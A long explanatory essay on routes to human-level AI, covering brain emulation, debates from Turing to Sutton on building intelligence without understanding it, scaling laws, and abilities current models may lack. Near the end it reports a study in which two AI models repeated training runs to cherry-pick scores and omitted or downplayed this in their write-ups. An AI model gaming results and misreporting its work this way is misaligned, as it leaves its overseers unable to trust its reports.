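The LineShine model has the right number of neurons but not the wiring of any person's brain. Its builders used MRI scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and estimate how strongly the blocks connect. Each block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons, and a computer chose the individual connections at random. The Fudan model also took its wiring from brain imaging. After fitting, its activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with a volunteer's scans. But each point in such a scan averages the activity of a huge number of cells, and many different networks could produce the same averages.

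The mouse model on Fugaku simulates far fewer neurons in much more biological detail. It draws on the Allen Institute's measurements of cell types and connections, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that a model of a monkey's whole brain could fit on the same computer, but that running a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude.

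The fly model built by Shiu's team, with about 127,000 very simple neurons, is better evidence for emulation than any of these larger simulations, because its wiring came from a real fly and its predictions held up in experiments on living flies. Anyone with a large enough computer can add neurons to a model, so a higher count doesn't show that the model is more like a brain.

### Giving it a body

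A brain cut off from its senses and muscles does not work normally for long, so an emulation would need at least a virtual body. Engineers can borrow much of the software for one from other fields. Robotics has fast programs for calculating movement and contact, and OpenSim, a free program from biomechanics, models human muscles and joints. One team connected a model of a zebrafish's visual circuits to a simulated body and then to a swimming robot, which held its position in moving water by sight alone. A virtual world can run as slowly as the brain model does, whereas a brain model controlling a robot would have to run in real time.

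It is less clear how closely the body must match the original. Motor skills depend on limb length and muscle strength, and hormones affect mood and motivation. But people who lose a limb or receive an artificial inner ear keep their memories and personality. If the emulation could learn, it could probably adapt to an approximate body, as patients adapt to an implant.

### Settings that nobody can record

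The weakest step in the pipeline is inferring function from structure. In a worm or a fish, researchers can hope to record the activity of most neurons and adjust the model to match. In a human brain, they would have to infer each neuron's settings from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues call this problem unsolved. They propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying that relationship to larger brains.

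In 2021 researchers recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. This is somewhat encouraging, because similar rules for a neuron's threshold or response speed would turn much of the problem into measurement. But the visible structure may not contain all the necessary information, and in that case more microscopes would not help. A rule that works in fish might also fail in people.

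Researchers could use human tissue to try the test proposed for worms and flies. Surgeons sometimes have to remove small pieces of living brain, and laboratories can keep slices alive long enough to record from their neurons. If a model could predict how a new patient's neurons respond from a scan alone, the method would look much more like engineering. The test would still cover only the parts of the brain that surgeons remove, usually from people with a disease, and the slices would have lost their long-distance connections.

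The finished emulation would also be hard to check. For a whole human brain, builders could compare it only with behaviour and blurred scans, and a model could match both with many of its settings wrong. Schons expects builders to fill the gaps with data from many individuals, and so expects the first emulations to be generic brains without any particular person's memories or personality.

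## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built?

People building an emulation would at least have a brain to copy. Someone who wants human-level AI by any means can ignore ion channels and electron microscopes, but has to decide what program to write. Researchers have disagreed since 1950 about whether anyone could write that program without first explaining how intelligence works.

### Turing, McCarthy and Dreyfus

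In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing called the problem of building a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation "mainly one of programming". He would have been surprised if such a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he thought computers were probably fast enough already. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion).

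Turing hoped for a quicker method: writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. Turing saw that teaching only this way would be slow, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so under this plan a machine could become intelligent without anyone understanding how.

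John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in 1955, thought the field needed new ideas. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. In a talk three years earlier, McCarthy (2004) guessed "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He did not expect faster computers, larger collections of hand-written facts or bigger neural networks to be enough to reach human-level AI.

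McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them. If a machine needed enormous amounts of calculation to match a person, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the task. He thought Go programs played poorly, for example, because they could not divide a position into parts and analyse each separately. But in the 2004 talk he accepted that a learning system might reach human level "without the understanding".

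The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that AI had even made a start. In 1965 he compared its researchers to alchemists, who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Early success can be mistaken for a step toward the final goal, as when someone trying to reach the moon counts climbing a tree as progress. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

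Dreyfus supported the charge with an argument about relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the race is decided by an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program could never finish checking every fact that might matter, but if it ignored the unlikely ones, it would sometimes lose to a person. He concluded that digital computers could not handle everyday language or recognize varied or distorted patterns.

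Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules but wrong about digital computers. He and his brother Stuart later described two early schools of AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics, whose members saw their work as idealised neuroscience. The horse race argument is strong against the logical school, whose programmers had to state the relevant facts in advance. It is much weaker against networks that learn from examples what tends to matter, and these run on ordinary digital chips. His warning about first steps is still good advice. Early success is weak evidence, but that does not mean any particular success will lead to no further progress.

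### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the most direct argument that understanding must come first. They were replying to Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. The core of their argument is:

1. Machines that intelligent need much better software, not only faster hardware.
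2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Such understanding comes more slowly as scientists discover how complicated the brain is.
4. So machines will not reach that level on Kurzweil's schedule.

Allen and Greaves called the slowdown in the third step the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They also thought breakthroughs arrive too irregularly to extrapolate the way Kurzweil extrapolated the falling price of computing.

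Allen and Greaves did consider alternatives to a theory of the brain. AI Impacts' outline of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists two: duplicating a brain and creating something equivalent from scratch. They replied that a duplicate would need rules for how its parts behave, which scientists mostly lack, and that AI research was far from success and subject to the same brake.

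Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces parts of his answer. He compared technology to a gas. No one can predict the path of a single molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas. He argued that a single research project is just as unpredictable, while the overall trend in price and capacity is regular. This is a reasonable defence of his forecasts for hardware but a weaker one for software, because he offered no comparable measure of progress towards a mind.

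Kurzweil also argued, as Byrnes later did, that the small size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. He estimated that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. Most of the brain's structure must therefore repeat, and what an adult knows beyond that design comes from experience, which an AI system can also have. A short design can still be very hard to work out, as Turing illustrated with his small program on the Manchester computer. But Kurzweil's argument makes Turing's other proposal more plausible, since a builder might need to write only a fairly small program that learns.

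The two sides disagreed less about the role of neuroscience than they appeared to. Kurzweil agreed that researchers should study types of neuron and how the brain's modules connect. But he wanted to use this knowledge to speed up AI, and he pointed out that much of AI had progressed without it.

The complexity brake has held up fairly well as a description of neuroscience. The discoveries about astrocytes and about plasticity over several seconds each gave modellers another process to include. But research can get harder without slowing down if more people do it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that maintaining the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and companies had hired them. AI Impacts objects that Allen measured neither the speed of progress nor the distance left, without which nobody can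 say whether slow progress will fall short by a given date. The argument depends most on its second step, because if that step is false, the brake on neuroscience hardly matters for AI.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, defended nearly the opposite principle. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thought the methods that made the best use of more computing were learning and search, in which a machine examines many possibilities. He gave four examples.

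| Task | Knowledge that researchers built in | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding of the game | Search, with learning from games the program played against itself |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
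| Vision | Edges, cylinders and other hand-chosen features | Deep networks with very little built in |

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, while the gains from adding expert knowledge to a program level off. The additions help immediately, but they often make the program harder to scale up. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. Sutton also thinks the contents of minds are too complicated for anyone to write down, so programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

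Go is a fair test between this view and McCarthy's. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The next year, a successor that started with only the rules became even stronger by playing against itself. Nobody had programmed either system to divide the board into parts, as McCarthy proposed. He could reasonably have replied that using so much computation showed how little the designers understood about Go, but the systems could still play at that level.

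Sutton's four examples are too few to establish a law, and he chose ones that suited his argument. His rule also does not specify how much computing a given ability will take. Brooks, who had earlier suggested that models of life lacked some unknown ingredient, replied within days that people had put plenty of ingenuity into the winning systems. His best example was convolution, which makes a vision network apply the same small filter everywhere in an image. Its designers had to recognise that an object remains the same kind of thing wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton himself mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep. The bitter lesson therefore counts against building in facts about the world or theories of how people think, but it does not show that researchers can manage without ideas about how to learn.

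### How training produces abilities

A language model starts with random weights. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, which developers call a token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its prediction error is

L = −ln p.

A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 has an error of 1.61. If the probability rises to 0.5, the error falls to 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

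w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

Here w is a weight and η sets the size of the step. If the slope ∂L/∂w is 2 and η is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002. Training repeats this for billions of weights over trillions of tokens.

Nobody specifies which abilities the model should acquire, but much of the text is hard to predict without certain abilities. The number after "417 + 268 =" is easy to predict for a system that can add, and the next line of a program is easier to predict for one that can follow what the program does. When there are too many cases to memorise, weights that carry out the calculation produce smaller errors than weights that store answers from the training text, so gradient descent tends to find weights that calculate.

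Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small example in 2023. They had trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It saw the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, and only after much more training did it get the others right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and to combine them with the identity

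cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

No one had given the network any trigonometry, and the researchers worked out its method only after it had learned the task. Large models contain many more mechanisms, most of them still unexplained.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, a modern version of Turing's rewards and punishments. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose 3 attempts out of 10 are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A simple version of the method subtracts the average reward, 0.3, from each attempt's reward, so correct attempts score +0.7 and wrong ones −0.3. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the scores.

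In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained this way without giving it any worked solutions. The model's reasoning grew longer, and it went back to check its steps more often, although the rewards depended only on the final answer and its format. Other researchers found some self-checking in the same model before this training, so the rewards probably strengthened a behavior it had learned from human writing.

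The order of the two stages matters because of Turing's point about information. A reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most one bit of information, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens, whereas ordinary text provides something to learn from at every token. A model with random weights would almost never solve a hard problem by luck, so the rewards would have almost nothing to reinforce.

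### What a scaling law predicts

The average prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add weights and data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and published this formula in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from the limited size of the model and of its training text.

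For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, it gives 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09, or about 1.81 (the terms shown are rounded). Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much. The increase in scale halves the error above the floor of 1.69, but the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token (e^(−L), a geometric average) rises only from about 14% to 16%.

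This formula is a curve fitted to experiments, not a theory of learning. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to part of the same data in 2024 and got noticeably different constants, including a floor of 1.82. Scaling laws still give AI developers something like the Wrights' wind tunnel, because developers can test a design on small models before paying for a large one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

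The formula cannot be used to predict what a model with an error of 1.81 will be able to do that a model with an error of 1.94 cannot. In OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, the version with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80%. The smooth curve of prediction error did not show that addition in particular was about to improve.

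Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). At 95% per digit, the figure is 81%. Steady improvement in accuracy on each digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability. This helps explain some jumps, and developers can sometimes forecast performance on a task once they have a smoother measure of it. But they still need to know which tasks to measure, and a smoother measure can give credit for partly correct answers that are useless to someone who needs the correct sum.

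### Building without a theory

Language models now converse, translate, write software and prove theorems. Their developers had no scientific theory of how people do these things, and still have none, so Allen and Greaves's second premise is false for these abilities. Their first premise is true but misleading, because it treats hardware and software as separate requirements. In a trained model, the weights contain most of what a programmer would once have had to write, and developers obtain the weights by using computing power to train the model on data.

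Turing was right that someone could teach a machine without understanding it, but he greatly underestimated the hardware it would take. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. At 16 binary digits each, they take up 2,800 times the storage he thought would be enough. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A machine doing a thousand operations a second would have needed about ten trillion years to finish. A cleverer program might need far less, as McCarthy believed, but nobody has found one.

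Pre-training depends on an enormous amount of writing by people who could already think, and this dependence is a possible defence of the premise that intelligence must be understood before it can be built. But the premise concerns what the builders must understand, and they can train a model on people's writing without having a theory of those people's minds. The Go program that learned from the rules alone had no human examples, though it did have a clear way to tell a win from a loss. Where an ability comes with neither plentiful examples nor a reliable check on the results, the record so far gives less reason for confidence that it can be built without such a theory.

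The success of these systems also does little to explain human thought. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker separates the scientific question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether larger models will become more capable. On the first, he points out that GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. That remains good evidence that GPT-3 and children learn differently. His doubts about the engineering have held up poorly. He observed that no one used GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief except as a demonstration, but people now use its successors for both.

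### Were the advances ideas or engineering?

It would be wrong to conclude that developers simply made the networks of 2011 bigger. At that time, networks for language usually read one word after another and carried forward a running summary. Information from distant words tended to fade, and a computer could not work on all the words of a passage at once during training. The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, instead scores how relevant each word is to each other word and turns the scores into shares of attention:

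share of word j = e^(s_j) / Σₖ e^(s_k).

If two earlier words have scores of 2 and 0, the network mixes their information in shares of 88% and 12%. It learns to assign the scores by gradient descent, as it learns everything else. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that an older type of network predicted the early words of a passage as well as a transformer did, but predicted later ones less well.

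The transformer was a design idea, not a discovery about human cognition. Its inventors wanted better and faster machine translation, and they knew they had succeeded because their scores went up.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is closer to engineering. Turing's paper included the principle of reward, and Ronald Williams had published the basic mathematics for neural networks by 1992. Later, pre-trained models could sometimes solve hard problems, so there were successes to reward. But the right method was not obvious. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers, and that neither had worked well enough. Finding out which combination of known parts works could be called either a small design idea or a large piece of engineering.

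It matters more whether extra computing could have replaced the idea. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given level of prediction error about every eight months since 2012. The estimate is very uncertain, but at that rate, matching a 2023 model with 2012 methods would have taken roughly 90,000 times as much computing, assuming the old methods could have matched it at all. An idea that saves that much computing is necessary in practice, even if unlimited computing could replace it in principle, just as AIXI is of no practical use because no real computer can run it.

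McCarthy was therefore right in 2004 that AI needed new ideas, though they were not the kind he was looking for, and bigger neural networks turned out to be a large part of the answer. Scott Aaronson, who debated Pinker in 2022, uses "engineering" more loosely. He argues that a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster would plainly count as superintelligent, so whether anyone can build one is "merely" an engineering question rather than a philosophical one. A machine can be possible in Aaronson's sense even if its builders have no design they could afford to run.

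An AI developer who says that no breakthrough is needed could mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that nobody has to explain human thought first, and the history of language models supports it. The strongest is that today's methods will reach human level with only more computing and data. The same history does not support that claim, because developers kept adding ideas as well as computing while the models improved. The claim in between is that the remaining ideas are of the size that laboratories already find by trying things and measuring the results. It fits the record since 2012 best, but it holds only if every missing idea will improve some score before anyone understands why it works.

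## Do current AI systems lack something that more scale cannot supply?

For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 AI researchers, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches with more computing and data was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

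The wording left open what counts as a current approach. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had been used in commercial models for only a few months, and much of the progress since then seems to have come from it. On Epoch AI's scale, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without that training have gained 6. Progress on other measures also sped up at about the same time, but Epoch AI cautions that these measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The respondents may have been right about scaling alone but underestimated what laboratories would soon add to it.

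Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in interviews around the start of 2026 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, but he suspected that AI would also need one or two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer or AlphaGo. He thought the missing abilities included continual learning, learning from a few examples and planning over long periods. Other researchers would add an understanding of the physical world and the originality to do research.

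### Learning on the job

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use, without separate retraining or losing earlier abilities. A person gets better at a new job over the first month, but a language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so it begins every conversation with the same ones. It can keep notes and reread them in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

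Simply letting the weights change during use causes a different problem. Suppose a small training step on a new task B moves the weights by −η g_B, where g_B is the slope of the error on B. The error on an old task A then changes by about

ΔL_A = −η (g_A · g_B).

If the two slopes point in partly opposite directions, their product is negative and the old error goes up. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this can be. They taught a small network to add one to a digit, then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first set of sums. Developers avoid this by mixing old and new material in one large training run, which is hard to repeat for every user each working day.

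In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which a model plays a complex board game repeatedly to see whether its play improves with experience. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn this way. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October issue that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That comparison is between older and newer models, so it doesn't show that any one model learned from its defeats.

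Richard Sutton considers this gap fundamental. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what people would say, not what will happen, and has no goal in the world by which to judge whether it acted well. He wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions throughout their lives. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is popular with people who believe in scaling, but he suspects that training on human writing is one more way of building in human knowledge, which the essay argues against.

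Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the same podcaster in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because a model that already knows most subjects and can read a company's entire codebase before starting may not need to learn on the job as a new employee does. This is plausible for documented work but less so for the unwritten knowledge an employee picks up by making mistakes. Notes help only if the model records the right lesson.

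Longer context windows have made the gap less of a problem but have not closed it. New methods exist at a small scale. In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a network in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, so that new material does not immediately overwrite old. They tested it on models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Learning from few examples

The gap Pinker pointed out between how much language GPT-3 and a child learn from has widened. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much language as a child hears by age ten at 10 million words a year. Once trained, though, a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its context window, and this ability has improved quickly.

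The clearest sign is Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, though R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* notes that this score required a custom adapter that preserved the model's reasoning. MindStudio, an AI software company, notes that OpenAI's launch chart compared the adapter result with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The benchmark's makers called Astra's performance a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. Much of the improvement came from reasoning training and the adapter, so scaling alone does not explain it. The improvement is also in what a model can work out within a session, and it does not reduce the enormous resources that pre-training needs.

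Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers this inefficiency central to the problem. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had been in an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He expects present methods to keep improving, but thinks they will still lack something important, the ability to generalise as well as people do. He compared a model to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, and said he would expect a better career from a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours. A teenager can also learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever helped to lead the turn to scaling at OpenAI, which gives his doubts some credibility, but his new company depends on there being something left to discover.

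The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued in December 2025 that AI researchers have concentrated on network designs and learning rules and neglected what the brain is trained to achieve. Language models are pre-trained on one simple objective, predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given the brain many reward signals, each of which guides learning in a particular situation or at a particular age. Marblestone builds on Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. For example, an inborn circuit could make a child flinch at small scuttling shapes. The learning part would come to predict the flinch, eventually even on hearing the word "spider", a link that no gene could have specified.

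This would explain how a small genome could produce such an efficient learner. But nobody has listed these signals, or shown that adding them to an artificial network greatly reduces the data it needs. Marblestone wants researchers to map brains partly to find the signals, so a connectome could be useful for AI even if nobody ran it as an emulation. A machine can reach human level at many kinds of work without learning efficiently. Inefficient learning matters most where examples are scarce, such as in a new branch of science.

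### Predicting the physical world

A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the system acted differently. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong basis for one. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build an alternative.

LeCun likes to compare a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

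16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, has received 9 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A person would need more than 170,000 years to read that much without a break. Yet a child gets about as much data by looking around, and most of what the child learns about objects isn't written in any book. One weakness of this comparison is that neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of the visual data adds little. Another is that people born blind receive none of this data and reason as well as anyone else. The leading models also now train on images as well as text.

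Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves. LeCun's preferred design predicts a summary of what comes next. An encoder E turns the current scene x and the later scene y into lists of numbers, and a predictor P, given an action a, tries to make the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

as small as possible. The encoder could cheat by giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero, so the training has to prevent this. To plan, the system tries out many possible actions in its model and picks the ones predicted to bring it closest to a picture of the goal.

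Meta tested such a system, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. It learned from over a million hours of internet video, then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. This is good evidence that learning from video reduces how much robot practice a system needs. It does little to show that language models are a dead end, since the two approaches can be combined and other laboratories are pursuing both. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced two months later, generates worlds that users can explore and that stay consistent for a few minutes. Progress in this area has come mostly from new kinds of data and training objectives, though these systems also needed a great deal of computing.

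### Work that takes days

Planning over long periods is hard to separate from everything else that a long task requires, including remembering the aim and noticing mistakes. The usual measure lumps these together. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve for each model, which in simplified form is

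p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) listed these horizons in May.

| Year | Model | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
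| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

That is more than ten doublings. But a model that succeeds only half the time is not much use to an employer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours, and 95% of the time only on tasks of up to 38 minutes.

Some parts of the trend are more reliable than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for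 errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in how the companies measure time and success could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Real tasks are messier, and much of the information they require is known to colleagues but not written down.

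Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on some abilities, but models did worse where judgment mattered. For instance, when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

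Paid work shows the same pattern. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The gap on long tasks has therefore narrowed most, through reasoning training as well as scale, but the best agent still failed most projects in this index.

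### Proofs and experiments

Sutton, LeCun, Sutskever and Marblestone raised these doubts before the autumn of 2026, when AI solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Those results make it harder to argue that language models can only recombine what people have written.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says, roughly, that even approximate solutions to a certain kind of puzzle are intractable to find. Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the construction in the proof completely new. An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the famous Riemann hypothesis, came out the same month. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked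 through that proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Below 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 18 billion. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and there is no version that people can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked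 the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages.

The proof also undermines an argument that LeCun has made since at least 2023. He reasoned that if a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, its chance of still being right after n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At an error rate of one in a million per line, a proof of 17 million lines would have about a four in a hundred million chance of being entirely correct. But the formula assumes that mistakes go uncaught, and Lean catches all of them.

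The main reason not to generalise too far from mathematics is that AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker. A proof checker costs little to run and gives an exact answer, and a wrong attempt does no harm. AI researchers have to compare a new training method with others in expensive, noisy experiments, and must decide which experiments are worth running.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this kind of originality directly. They asked two models to come up with something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. In SDPO, a model reassesses its attempt using feedback such as an error message, then trains on the difference between the tokens it chose and those it would now choose. This provides a signal for every token instead of a single reward for the attempt,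 which eases the shortage of information that Turing saw in teaching by reward.

Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and over the same running time it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not help.

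Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described some of these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Scores vary by chance, so if they typically vary by one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points without any real improvement. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

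A lack of originality can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble carrying out a known experimental idea. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, though still below the original, and Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. But this evidence comes from a few attempts at a single invention, and most human researchers would not have invented SDPO in a few weeks either.

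Other tests of research have had similar results. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents had to design their own experiments and measures of success for 25 machine-learning research problems within 12 hours. All five models fell below the target.

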